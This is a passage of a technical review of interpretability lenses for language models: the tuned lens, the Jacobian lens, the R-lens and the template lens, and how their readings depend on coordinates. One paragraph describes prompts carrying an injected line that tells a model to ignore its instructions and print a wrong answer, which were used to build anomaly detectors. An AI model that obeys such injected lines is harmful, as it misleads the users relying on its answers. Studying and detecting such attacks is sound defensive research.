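- The average probability that the tuned lens gave each token closely matched the model's final average.
- Common words dominated only in early layers, although every layer's translator had the same training loss.
- When they retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the loss cut by a factor of 1,000, "the" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers.

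We would expect the first two from a lens that defaults to word frequencies wherever it can't decode the state. The third is better evidence, since a lens that could output any constant distribution should have made "the" very rare. But the translator's output still passes through the model's unembedding matrix, and a constant that makes "a", "of" and "and" more likely may also make "the" more likely. The most direct test would be to remove $b_\ell$ and repeat the measurement. Gupta and colleagues did not do this, but their translators are public, so it would take little effort.

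Other models may not behave like Claude Sonnet 4.5 here. In a small Mamba model, Paulo and colleagues found that the tuned lens showed the input tokens in early layers, so its output there depended on the input. Like GPT-2, Mamba uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so its early states are already close to readable.

A translator can also make meaningless vectors look meaningful. Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to project the weights of a small Pythia model onto the vocabulary, and scored each list of top tokens by how similar the tokens were to each other. For the output weights of MLP neurons, the average score rose from 0.080 with the logit lens to 0.163 with the tuned lens. But the score for randomly shuffled weights also rose, from 0.069 to 0.153, so the gap between real and shuffled weights hardly changed. The gap grew for some other weights, but the improvement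 was much smaller in early experiments on larger models.

### When is it the right tool?

The tuned lens suits questions about the model's final prediction, such as how early one could recover it from the hidden states. Gupta and colleagues checked one such reading without the lens. They gave models multiple-choice questions with options A to D and replaced the hidden state at the answer position with one from a task whose answers were "positive" and "negative". Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter when they replaced the state in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they replaced it in a later one.

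The tuned lens had suggested a similar division. At some layer, the valid options filled the top ranks, and later layers selected one of them. That layer matched the switch in the replacement experiment for three of the four models. In Llama3-8B it came later than the switch, partly because the word "neutral", which was not an option, stayed near the top.

Comparisons between kinds of words need more care. Gupta and colleagues found that when the model's final prediction was a function word like "the", that word first reached the top rank around layer 5, while nouns and verbs did so at about layer 20. They conclude that function words need less computation, but a lens that defaults to common words in early layers would give much the same result for any model. A fair comparison would subtract what a constant prediction achieves at each layer.

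The tuned lens can also help measure how difficult a question is. Belrose and colleagues recorded the layer after which Pythia 12B's top answer stopped changing, and compared it with the point in training when the model settled on its answer. On all eleven tasks they reported, answers that took longer to learn also tended to settle in later layers. The correlation was stronger with the tuned lens than with the logit lens on eight of the tasks. On a task about whether two questions mean the same thing, it was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens.

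The tuned lens can also help detect unusual inputs. Belrose and colleagues added a line to multiple-choice prompts telling Pythia 12B to ignore its instructions and print a wrong answer. They trained anomaly detectors on the tuned lens's layer-by-layer predictions for normal prompts only. These detectors separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly on five of nine tasks, and usually did better than detectors based on the logit lens. However, a simpler method that measures how far a middle-layer state lies from the normal ones did just as well on those five tasks. The tuned lens clearly beat this method on only one of the nine.

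For these uses, it does no harm if the lens anticipates the answer, and it may even help, but it is a problem when someone wants to know which layer produces a behaviour. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses both lenses to compare models, but treats the readings as a measure of how accessible a prediction is, not of a layer's causal importance. Pettyjohn and colleagues found that the places in a model where their lenses showed a behaviour most clearly were not always the places where intervening changed it most.

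## What does a lens built from causal effects show?

The tuned lens learns which predictions usually follow from a hidden state, so it can show an answer before the model has computed it. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, instead measures the causal effect of a small change in the hidden state on the end of the model. Anthropic researchers introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find the words a model is ready to output, whether or not it outputs them.

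### From slopes to a readout

For a function with one input and one output, the slope is how much the output changes relative to a small change in the input. A hidden state in a middle layer has thousands of entries, and there is a slope from each of them to each entry of the final state. The Jacobian is the table of all these slopes, and it contains about 26 million of them for a model with 5,120 entries per state. Multiplying the Jacobian by a small change in the hidden state gives the approximate change in the final state. The approximation gets worse for larger changes because the later layers aren't linear.

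Attention carries information forwards, so a change at position $t$ can affect the final state at $t$ and at every later position $t'$. Each pair of positions in a prompt $x$ has its own Jacobian, $D_\ell(x,t,t')$. Gurnee and colleagues average over all these pairs and over many prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{t'\ge t}\big[D_\ell(x,t,t')\big].$$

The J-lens multiplies a state by this matrix and then applies the model's own output steps:

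$$\mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell).$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. Unlike the tuned lens, the J-lens adds no constant and uses a measured matrix instead of a trained one.

Each token also gets a direction of its own at each layer, which is its row of $W_U J_\ell$. Leaving aside normalization, the token's score is the inner product of this direction with the state. Researchers can use the same direction to change the state. To swap "spider" for "ant", they find the amounts $c_s$ and $c_a$ of the two directions $v_s$ and $v_a$ that best fit the state, then exchange them:

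$$h' = h + (c_a - c_s)\,v_s + (c_s - c_a)\,v_a.$$

The rest of the state stays the same. Barez and colleagues consider this an important advantage over the logit and tuned lenses, which researchers use mainly for reading. Researchers can also apply an averaged Jacobian to weights. *DV-Lens* (2026) does this to find which words a column of a weight matrix promotes after the later layers have acted on it. Geva and colleagues had projected such weights directly.

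### What does the averaging remove?

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a direction's general tendency to make the model say a word with its effects specific to that prompt. Suppose a small push along the "spider" direction raises the logit of "spider" by 1 in every text, since any text with a spider in it may mention the spider later. In a text with a question about how many legs the animal has, the push also raises the logit of "8" by 3. From that text alone, the direction seems to mean "8". But if one text in a thousand contains such a question, the average effect is 1 for "spider" and 0.003 for "8", so the lens shows "spider".

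This is meant to keep the J-lens from skipping ahead, as the tuned lens tends to do. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the work, call the averaging "the conceptual heart of the method". But the lens may miss a direction that affects the output only in rare contexts, or has opposite effects in different ones, because its average effect will be small.

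Including later positions also helps the lens detect facts that the model retrieves before it needs them. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026). At "Jordan", the model already retrieves facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago", before the prompt shows which of them it will need. "Basketball" is an unlikely next token at that position but a likely one a few words later. The logit lens was built to read the next token, while the J-lens also counts effects on later ones.

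The J-lens can therefore show words unrelated to the text the model is writing. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first across a range of layers, then ranked the rest of the word first in layers near the end. When they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 during the same copying task, the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven". Without such instructions, the lens almost never showed the target words.

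### How to fit the lens

The algorithm is simple, although it involves a lot of computation:

1. Run the model on a sequence of 128 tokens and store the hidden states at every layer and position.
2. Choose one entry of the final state and add up its values across all positions. Backpropagation then gives the gradient of this sum with respect to every stored state.
3. Average these gradients over the positions in each layer, which gives one row of $J_\ell$ for every layer at once.
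4. Repeat for every other entry of the final state to complete the matrices.
5. Do the same for 1,000 sequences of ordinary text and average the results.

The gradient at each position leaves out earlier positions because a position can't affect the ones before it. Step 2 uses a sum where the formula has an average, but this only multiplies the matrix by a constant, which the final normalization cancels.

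Fitting the J-lens to a model with 5,120 entries per state takes 5,120 backward passes for each sequence, but a few sequences are enough. In tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens performed better than both other lenses with as few as ten sequences, or 1,280 tokens, and more data improved it only modestly. Nanda reports that fitting a lens to a model with 397 billion parameters took about an hour on eight GPUs, using four prompts.

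Gurnee and colleagues found that most other choices made little difference, including using medians instead of means and holding the attention patterns fixed while computing the gradients. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they usually measured effects on the state just before the last block, because including that block sometimes added meaningless tokens to the readings.

### Which lens finds the unspoken step?

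To compare the three lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six kinds of prompt in which the model needs a known intermediate concept. The concept is always a single token and appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026) uses similar prompts for five of these, which provide most of the examples here:

| Kind of prompt | Example | Intermediate concept |
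| --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-step facts | The colour of the fourth planet from the Sun | Mars |
| Multilingual | The opposite of "grande", asked in Spanish | small |
| Association | A woman can't buy groceries without strangers pointing at her | fame |
| Order of operations | (3 + 4) × 2 | seven |
| Poetry | A line ending in "fog", with a dog implied but not named | dog |
| Typo | A sentence containing "resturant" | restaurant |

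They read each prompt at one position and counted the concept as recovered if it was among the top $k$ tokens at any layer. They combined the results for many values of $k$ into a score that equals 1 if the concept always ranks first. The J-lens scored highest on all six kinds of prompt. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step facts and associations, but substantial for the other four. The tuned lens scored lowest and recovered almost nothing for associations and poetry. For those two kinds, they read the prompt at a full stop or line break, where the next token reveals little about the concept.

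This test doesn't penalize a lens for showing irrelevant words alongside the right one, and it gives full credit even if the right word appears at only one layer. Nanda points out that giving full credit for a single layer probably understates the J-lens's advantage in earlier layers, because many concepts are still present in late layers, where the logit lens also works well.

The researchers next removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept. On the multi-step facts, removing the J-lens direction changed the model's output about twice as much as removing either of the others, measured by KL divergence. Some of this advantage is expected, because J-lens directions come from measuring effects on the output. A larger change also doesn't show that the direction represents the right concept.

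Swaps provide better evidence, because a swap succeeds only if the output changes to one particular answer. Swapping "Mars" for another planet, for example, should make the model give that planet's colour. In all three sizes of Claude tested, swaps along J-lens directions produced the expected answer substantially more often than swaps along the other lenses' directions, even though the J-lens accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in a state.

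The ranking reverses for next-token prediction, where the tuned lens did best and the J-lens did worst, with a higher KL divergence from the model's output than the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues see this as a strength because the J-lens isn't meant to anticipate the output. But a broken lens would also predict the next token badly, so the evidence for the J-lens has to come from the recovery and swap results.

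### Where the lenses agree and disagree

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses with each other at every layer, using both the directions they assign to each token and the tokens they rank first. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fall into four ranges of depth, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Depth | How the lenses compare | What they show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–33 | No two lenses agree on the top token, and the J-lens directions are nearly perpendicular to the others | Very little that makes sense |
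| About 38–58 | The J-lens directions turn towards the logit lens's, from a cosine similarity near 0 to about 0.7, but the top tokens still differ | Intermediate concepts in the J-lens, mostly noise in the logit lens |
| About 62–92 | The J-lens and logit lens increasingly agree, while the tuned lens differs from both | Intermediate concepts in the J-lens and logit lens, the coming output in the tuned lens |
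| Last few layers | All three agree | The next token |

On a question about the colour of Mars, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but only fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58. So the J-lens's main advantage is in the second range. The logit lens is often nearly as good for checking whether a concept appears at all, and Gurnee and colleagues describe it as very useful in practice.

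### Words longer than one token

The J-lens has a direction for each token but none for a concept that takes several. When Claude was considering blackmail, the lens showed only "black" and "ext". Gurnee and colleagues built a template lens for about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that stop just before the word would appear. The researchers averaged the model's states at the end of these passages, subtracted the average for all other words, and adjusted for how the entries of the state vary together. This direction separates contexts where the model is about to say the word from contexts where it isn't. The template lens showed "blackmail" as a whole word, and swapping its direction for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. The template lens's accuracy stayed about the same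 for concepts of one to four tokens, while the J-lens's fell sharply. But each word takes a few hundred forward passes, someone has to choose the vocabulary in advance, and the lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

### Why did the J-lens fail on GPT-2?

An amateur researcher fitted the J-lens to GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium and concluded that it doesn't work on either. The researcher compared it with the logit lens on 60 prompts, using how highly each lens ranked the model's own top prediction. The J-lens did better at none of the 11 layers tested in the small model and at one of 23 in the medium one, where the two lenses were one rank apart. The J-lens was first fitted on only 30 sequences, but refitting it on 150 for the small model made no real difference. A coding error seems unlikely, because the gradients matched the effects of directly changing the states.

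This result mostly agrees with the original work, where the J-lens was also the worst of the three at predicting Claude's next token. The GPT-2 test did not cover intermediate concepts. The logit lens is also unusually hard to beat on GPT-2, whose middle states are already close to output coordinates.

In a second part of the test, at layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the J-lens also did worse at predicting the tokens one to five positions ahead, by about 8 to 9 nats, or a factor of several thousand in probability. This result is harder to dismiss, because one would expect a lens that counts effects on later tokens to predict them better. The gap may be so large because most words in any short stretch of text are common ones, which reveal little about the concepts a model is using. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat J-lens readings as forecasts of the next few words.

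The same experiments revealed a problem with scoring lenses by token rank. GPT-2's final normalization ends with a learned scaling $\gamma$ and a learned shift $\beta$. If $\hat{x}$ is the standardized vector before these two steps, the logit of token $t$ is

$$z_t = w_t\cdot(\gamma\odot\hat{x}) + w_t\cdot\beta,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The second term is the same for every state, so it favours the same tokens whatever the model is processing. In GPT-2 small, its correlation with the logarithm of a token's frequency was 0.66. Without this term, the typical rank of the correct token at the first layer fell from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens. Much of the apparent accuracy of both lenses at that layer therefore came from a built-in preference for common tokens. The J-lens still lost at every layer.

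In another attempt, keeping only the largest 1% of entries in $J_\ell$ made the J-lens score better than the logit lens at seven of the 11 layers. These scores were misleading, because this version ranked only nine different tokens first across all 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Llama and Qwen models normalize without a shift, so they don't have this term, but checking how many different tokens a lens returns is worthwhile for any model.

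### What happens on larger open models?

Nanda and two colleagues ran a more relevant replication on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, with a lens fitted on 25 prompts. They wrote their own versions of the six tests. The multilingual and typo tests replicated, but the poetry and arithmetic tests failed. Scores on the association test were poor, but Nanda counts it as a success because related words ranked much higher than others.

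On multi-step facts, a successful swap may not show that the model reasoned in steps. When a question asks for the capital of the country that makes champagne, swapping "France" for another country should lead the model to that country's capital instead of "Paris". But the directions for "France" and "Paris" may both contain some "Frenchness", so the swap could change the answer directly. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept in the middle layers worked better than swapping the answer, which is evidence against this explanation. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, and that the failures on poetry and arithmetic came from a weaker model or from mistakes in the experiment.

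Those explanations are plausible, but the strongest evidence for the J-lens still comes from Claude models, which outsiders can't inspect. Nanda is nonetheless persuaded that the J-lens finds real intermediate steps better than the logit lens does. He expects it to miss some concepts and show others that aren't there, so he would use it in audits mainly to suggest explanations that researchers then test.

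*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) suggests why results differ between models. It studies transformers that pass a state through the same blocks repeatedly. When one of these models had to think of a sport without naming it, the J-lens gave the sport a probability of 0.54 at a middle layer, where the logit lens showed only fragments of punctuation. In another model, Huginn-0125, the logit lens already showed the right word weakly throughout, and the J-lens mainly made it stand out more. These are single examples chosen as typical, but like the GPT-2 result, they suggest that the J-lens has less to correct when a model's states are already close to output coordinates.

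The model's vocabulary also affects what the J-lens can show. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases that would take several tokens in English. Nanda's team found that tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared in the J-lens when the model read puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. Steering the model away from these tokens made it less likely to recognize a pun or continue a rhyme. These results are preliminary and come from a few hand-picked prompts, but an English-only vocabulary might have hidden the pattern entirely.

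### When is an average slope a good summary?

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, ask what the averaged Jacobian approximates. Let $y$ be the average of the final states at the current position and all later ones. The best linear prediction of $y$ from a middle state $h$, judged by squared error, has the matrix

$$W^* = \mathrm{Cov}(y,h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

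They show that if the states follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and the later layers are reasonably smooth, then

$$\mathbb{E}[J] = W^*.$$

Under these conditions, averaging slopes gives the same matrix as fitting a linear regression. In practice, the later layers are nonlinear, so no linear map can reproduce them fully, and real states aren't Gaussian, so the average slope differs from the best linear fit. In Qwen3-8B, both errors shrink towards the last layers, which may help explain why the J-lens reads early layers so badly.

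The theorem seems to conflict with Nanda's explanation of why the J-lens beats the tuned lens. He argues that regression captures everything that tends to accompany a concept, including the results of later computation, while a Jacobian measures the effect of a tiny change, too small to trigger that computation. If the two methods gave the same matrix, they could not differ in this way.

The conflict goes away when states are far from Gaussian. Suppose an entry $x$ is 0 in 99 texts out of 100 and 10 in the other one, and that later layers compute $\max(0, x-5)$. The slope of this function is 0 in the 99 texts and 1 in the last, so the average slope is 0.01. A regression line passes through (0, 0) and (10, 5), so its slope is 0.5. The regression slope reflects what the later layers do when the concept is strongly present, which barely affects the average slope. Dehaene and colleagues note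 that activations along J-lens directions are "spiky", and the two methods differ for distributions of this kind.

The template lens provides some indirect support. Gurnee and colleagues justify it with the same mathematical result, which would make it close to the J-lens if states were Gaussian, but it sometimes skips ahead. The tuned lens also differs from the J-lens in that it learns to match the next-token prediction rather than an average of later states. Fitting a regression to the J-lens's target and running it on the six tests would show which difference matters more.

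Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total squared size of the Jacobians. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or a close neighbour. Others involve a few positions that affect many later ones or are affected by many earlier ones. Keeping only the largest 20% of pairs improved the lens on Qwen3-8B. On average, the intermediate concept reached the top ten at 22.1 combinations of layer and position per prompt, up from 18.7. Keeping only the largest 1% lowered this average to 16.5.

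Their results also qualify the idea that later positions give the J-lens its advantage. Leaving out the effect of each position on itself lowered the average to 15.0, while keeping only that effect gave 17.1. For multi-step facts, the effects on later positions alone matched the full lens, but for order of operations, using them alone halved the figure. The right positions to average over may therefore depend on what one is looking for.

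### Are the early layers really empty?

The J-lens shows little of interest in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether those layers contain no concepts the model could put into words, or whether the lens fails to read them. The R-lens, a variant described in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, suggests that the J-lens fails to read them.

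Small errors may build up as gradients pass backwards through many layers. The R-lens is designed to limit this with three changes to the backward pass. It treats the divisor in each normalization and the nonlinear factor in each MLP's activation function as constants. Where an MLP multiplies two signals, the R-lens gives each half the gradient. The model's forward computation and the rest of the algorithm are unchanged.

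The R-lens found intermediate concepts more often than the J-lens on every model tested except the smallest of each type, and its lead was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. It also found them in earlier layers. On a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens showed it at layer 14. At the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens never ranked "Italy" in the top 1,000.

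These early readings call for some caution because the layer 2 state at "sushi" contains little more than the word itself. "Japan" is strongly associated with "sushi", so a linear map could turn one into the other before the model has done so. That would be a milder form of skipping ahead. The modified gradient also no longer measures the true effect of a small change, so the R-lens has less causal meaning than the J-lens.

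An ablation test on 30 multi-step questions addresses part of this concern. On nearly all the models, removing the R-lens directions for the intermediate concepts reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit lens directions. When the researchers removed the directions only from the first half of the layers, the result held except on the two smaller mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. So the early states seem to contain something the model uses, although it may be information that the model later combines into the concept "Japan" rather than the concept itself.

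*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) provides a separate comparison using its Concept Lens, which takes high-ranking tokens from another lens and has the model complete them into phrases, such as "black" into "black hole". It then scores each phrase by how well the model's representation of it matches the original state. On 2,400 prompts for each of five open models, the right phrase reached the top ten 54.5% of the time when the first tokens came from the R-lens, 36.6% with the J-lens, and 21.7% with the template lens alone. The prompt is also in the model's context when it completes a phrase, and the model produced the full concept 89.9% of the time when given the correct first token. The prompt may therefore supply much of the wording, but it was available with both the R-lens and the J-lens, so it doesn't explain why the R-lens did better.

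Anyone can repeat these comparisons with fairly little compute. The public collection *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* contains matching J-lenses and R-lenses for eight open models, all fitted on 25 prompts.

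## How far does a reading depend on the choice of coordinates?

The numbers in a hidden state are coordinates, so they depend on the choice of axes. The axes are set by a basis, which is a set of vectors from which one can build every vector in the space in exactly one way by scaling and adding. In the standard basis for two dimensions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the state (3, 1) is three steps along the first axis and one along the second. With different axes, the same state would have different coordinates.

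A logit lens can go badly wrong if a layer's axes differ from those of the output matrix. In the earlier example, the rows of the unembedding matrix were (2, 0) for "Paris", (0, 2) for "Rome" and (1, 1) for "the". Suppose that the layer stores its state turned by 90 degrees, and that the next layer turns it back before doing anything else. A quarter turn takes (x, y) to (−y, x), so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3):

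| Stored state | Logits for "Paris", "Rome", "the" | Reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 1) | 6, 2, 4 | "Paris", 87% |
| (−1, 3) | −2, 6, 2 | "Rome", 98% |

The layer's information and the model's output are the same in both cases, but the lens now gives a different city with higher confidence, and the reading shows no sign of the problem.

### Same content, different axes

Separately trained models seem to differ in roughly this way. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato’s Key*, tested this by moving single hidden states between language models. For example, one model (the recipient) reads "The capital of Germany is" and would normally answer "Berlin". The researchers took another model's state at "France", converted it, and put it in place of the recipient's state at "Germany". The transfer worked if the recipient then answered "Paris". The conversion from a donor state $z_A$ was

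$$\hat z_B = \mu_B + sR(z_A - \mu_A),$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the two models' average states, $R$ is a rotation (possibly with a reflection) and $s$ is a single scaling factor. They fitted the conversion on fewer than 5,000 facts that both models could recall.

Across 20 pairs drawn from 12 models, the recipient gave the donor's answer in a median of 41% of cases. The recipient's own state for "France" worked 55% of the time, and controls such as random rotations never exceeded 2.2%. Going through a third model on the way barely lowered the success rate.

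More flexible conversions rarely did better. Ridge regression, which can fit any linear map, was significantly worse than the rotation for 11 of the 20 pairs and better for only one. An unrestricted map with millions of entries can easily fit noise in so few examples, so this result doesn't show that the models differ only by a rotation. A rescaled version of the same regression did about as well as the rotation. The test also covered only one kind of state, at the last token of a fact's subject.

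*Features of SAEs are universal* reports something similar for nine copies of the small model Pythia-70m, trained independently from different random seeds. An SAE from one copy fails badly on the activations of another, but the features match, up to an unknown rotation. This makes sense because random initialization favours no direction in the residual stream, so each training run can end up with different axes. We shouldn't expect a lens or steering vector from one model to work on another unless the two share a starting point, as LLaMA and Vicuna do.

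Layers of the same model share a residual stream, which limits how far their axes can differ, but the covariance comparison by Belrose and colleagues suggests that they still drift somewhat. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, found a similar problem in a transformer he had designed to have interpretable units. In the middle of the network, the ordinary output matrix couldn't decode what the units wrote, while a tuned lens made the computation behind a prediction visible several layers earlier. He attributes this to rotated coordinates, which is probably part of the explanation. But a tuned lens can also show an answer before the model has computed it, so an earlier reading isn't enough to show that the axes rotated.

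### Which readouts survive?

If someone applies one rotation $Q$ to the whole model, the logit lens is safe. Each state becomes $Qh$ and each row of the unembedding matrix becomes $Qw_t$. Rotations preserve inner products, so

$$(Qw_t)\cdot(Qh) = w_t\cdot h.$$

Many current models use RMS normalization, which divides a state by the root mean square of its entries. The root mean square depends only on the state's length, which a rotation preserves. The learned gains that follow multiply each entry separately, so a rotation would change their effect, but one can first absorb them into the next matrix without changing what the model computes.

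The trouble comes when one layer alone changes. Suppose it stores $Mh_\ell$ in place of $h_\ell$, where $M$ is any invertible matrix, and the next layer starts by applying $M^{-1}$. The logit lens fails because it doesn't include that conversion. The Jacobian does include it, since it measures the effect of everything that comes later. The new Jacobian is $J_\ell M^{-1}$, and

$$(J_\ell M^{-1})(Mh_\ell) = J_\ell h_\ell.$$

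The J-lens therefore gives the same scores as before. For the tuned lens, replacing the translator's matrix $A_\ell$ with $A_\ell M^{-1}$ also gives the same readout, so an optimally trained lens is unaffected. In practice, training may not find this matrix, because it starts from the identity and stops after a few hundred steps. The low-rank translators that Pettyjohn and colleagues used on Llama-3.3-70B don't have this guarantee even with optimal training, since a translator that must stay close to the identity generally can't undo a large rotation.

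If the layer also added a constant vector that the next layer subtracted, only the tuned lens could correct for it, because a slope contains no information about a constant offset.

Scores are only one way to use a lens, however. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers also measure cosine similarities with J-lens directions, rebuild states from a small number of them (a sparse decomposition), and remove individual directions. These operations depend on lengths and angles, which rotations preserve but other linear maps do not:

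| Readout | Rotate the whole model | Rotate one layer | Stretch one layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit lens | Same | Different | Different |
| J-lens scores | Same | Same | Same |
| Optimally trained tuned lens | Same | Same | Same |
| Cosine similarity of two states in the layer | Same | Same | Different |
| Sparse decomposition into J-lens directions | Same | Same | Different |
| Effect of removing a J-lens direction | Same | Same | Different |

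The last row matters most for causal experiments, and the toy example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the layer stores the second entry of its state at double size, so (3, 1) becomes (3, 2). To give the same scores, the token directions must become (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0.5). The standard way to remove a direction $v$ from a state is

$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{v\cdot h}{v\cdot v}\,v.$$

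In the original coordinates, removing the direction for "the" leaves (1, −1). The logits for "Paris", "Rome" and "the" are then 2, −2 and 0, and "Paris" has the highest probability, at 87%. In the stretched coordinates, the same procedure leaves (−0.2, 0.4). The logits are then −0.4, 0.4 and 0, and "Rome" has the highest probability, at 47%. Both ablations bring the logit for "the" to zero, but they change the other two logits differently.

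Measures of how much of a state a lens accounts for also depend on the choice of coordinates. Gurnee and colleagues split vectors for various concepts into a part made from 16 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance. But when they swapped one concept for another at matched strength, the new concept reached the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials using the J-lens part and 5% using the remainder. This difference in effect is real, but the split and the 6–7% figure depend on using ordinary lengths and angles.

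That assumption has some basis, because RMS normalization divides by ordinary length at every block, and real transformers don't stretch a layer only to undo it immediately. I expect cosines in the residual stream to be more meaningful than the stretching argument alone suggests, though the learned gains still make blocks weight some entries more than others.

### Adding the same vector to every token

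The unembedding matrix is also ambiguous, because adding one vector $c$ to every row changes every logit by the same amount, $c\cdot h$, which softmax cancels. Subtracting (2, 0) from each row in the example gives (0, 0) for "Paris", (−2, 2) for "Rome" and (−1, 1) for "the". The state (3, 1) now has logits of 0, −4 and −2 instead of 6, 2 and 4, and the probabilities are unchanged. But the row for "Paris" is now zero, so it has no direction to remove or compare with others.

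This can also mislead someone who plots a token's raw logit across layers. Between the middle state (3, 1) and the final state (1, 3), the logit for "Paris" falls from 6 to 2 with the original rows but stays at 0 with the shifted ones. The gap between "Paris" and "Rome" goes from 4 to −4 with both sets of rows. Plotting this gap, or the token's logit minus the average across the vocabulary, is safer. Directions for single tokens in the J-lens have the same problem, since a shift in the unembedding matrix adds a common vector to all of them.

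### Reading a concept and writing it

A hidden state and a row of the unembedding matrix have the same number of entries, so it is tempting to treat them as the same kind of object. The stretching example shows that they aren't. When the second entry of the state doubled, the second entry of each row had to halve. In general, if $M$ converts states, then it also converts anything the model adds to them, such as a neuron's output. A direction $r$ that reads from the state has to change in the opposite way:

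$$(M^{-\top}r)\cdot(Mh) = r\cdot h.$$

Mathematicians call the two kinds of object vectors and covectors. The difference is easy to miss because $M^{-\top}$ equals $M$ when $M$ is a rotation.

Even when nobody changes the coordinates, the direction that reads a feature can differ from the direction that changes only that feature's score. Suppose a model reads "French" with the direction (1, 0) and "city" with (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to a state raises both scores by 1. To raise only the "French" score, one has to add (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away from (1, 0).

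J-lens directions are slopes, so strictly speaking they are for reading, but Gurnee and colleagues also use them successfully for writing. They asked Claude to think of an item in a category, then swapped the J-lens direction for the item it chose with the direction for another item. The new item reached the top five outputs in 88% of trials. However, the derivation doesn't guarantee that adding such a direction changes only the intended concept. Sparse decomposition also mixes reading and writing directions, since it tries to rebuild a state, which is a sum of written vectors, from directions meant for reading.

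A neuron's input can be easy to interpret even when its output is not. Oskin found that most units in his model's feedforward layers responded selectively to some kind of input, but only about half had outputs that decoded to a recognizable category of words. The ones he couldn't name tended to involve abstract concepts.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose a way to convert between reading and writing. They start from the idea that concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a word and its grammatical gender, should be perpendicular. Ordinary inner products don't guarantee this, so they define a causal inner product

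$$\langle a,b\rangle_C = a^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(w)^{-1}\,b,$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(w)$ is the covariance of the rows of the unembedding matrix across the vocabulary. Multiplying a reading direction $r$ by $\mathrm{Cov}(w)^{-1}$ gives the matching direction to add. If someone stretches the coordinates, the covariance changes in exactly the way needed to keep these angles the same. Adding a constant to every row has no effect on the covariance either.

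The proposal removes both ambiguities by assuming that independent concepts are statistically unrelated in a token picked at random from the vocabulary. This can hold only approximately, because a vocabulary contains many word fragments and rare symbols, each counted as often as "the". The covariance also describes the final layer's coordinates, but one could compute a similar covariance from the J-lens directions of a middle layer and test whether swaps then affect fewer unrelated concepts.

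### Why neurons are different

None of the spaces discussed so far has a preferred set of axes. The neurons inside an MLP do provide one, because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own input. For example, the function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (3, −1) into (3, 0). If we first rotate (3, −1) by 90 degrees, we get (1, 3), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −1) instead of (3, 0). We therefore can't rotate the neurons without changing what the layer computes. A basis that the architecture singles out in this way is called a privileged basis.

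This proves only that the neuron axes differ from other axes, not that each neuron has a meaning. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) finds that the choice of activation function causes representations to align with particular axes, which are not always the neuron axes. It also finds neurons in a variety of networks that seem to represent a single concept.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, show how much the choice of coordinates matters within a single MLP. They looked for the smallest set of components that lets Llama 3.1 8B predict the right verb after phrases like "The parents". To test a set, they replaced everything outside it with average values and measured how much of the logit gap between singular and plural verbs remained. The sets were about 100 times smaller when the components were neuron activations than when they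 were entries of the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. The activations and the output entries contain closely related information, but the nonlinear function acts on the activations, not the output entries.

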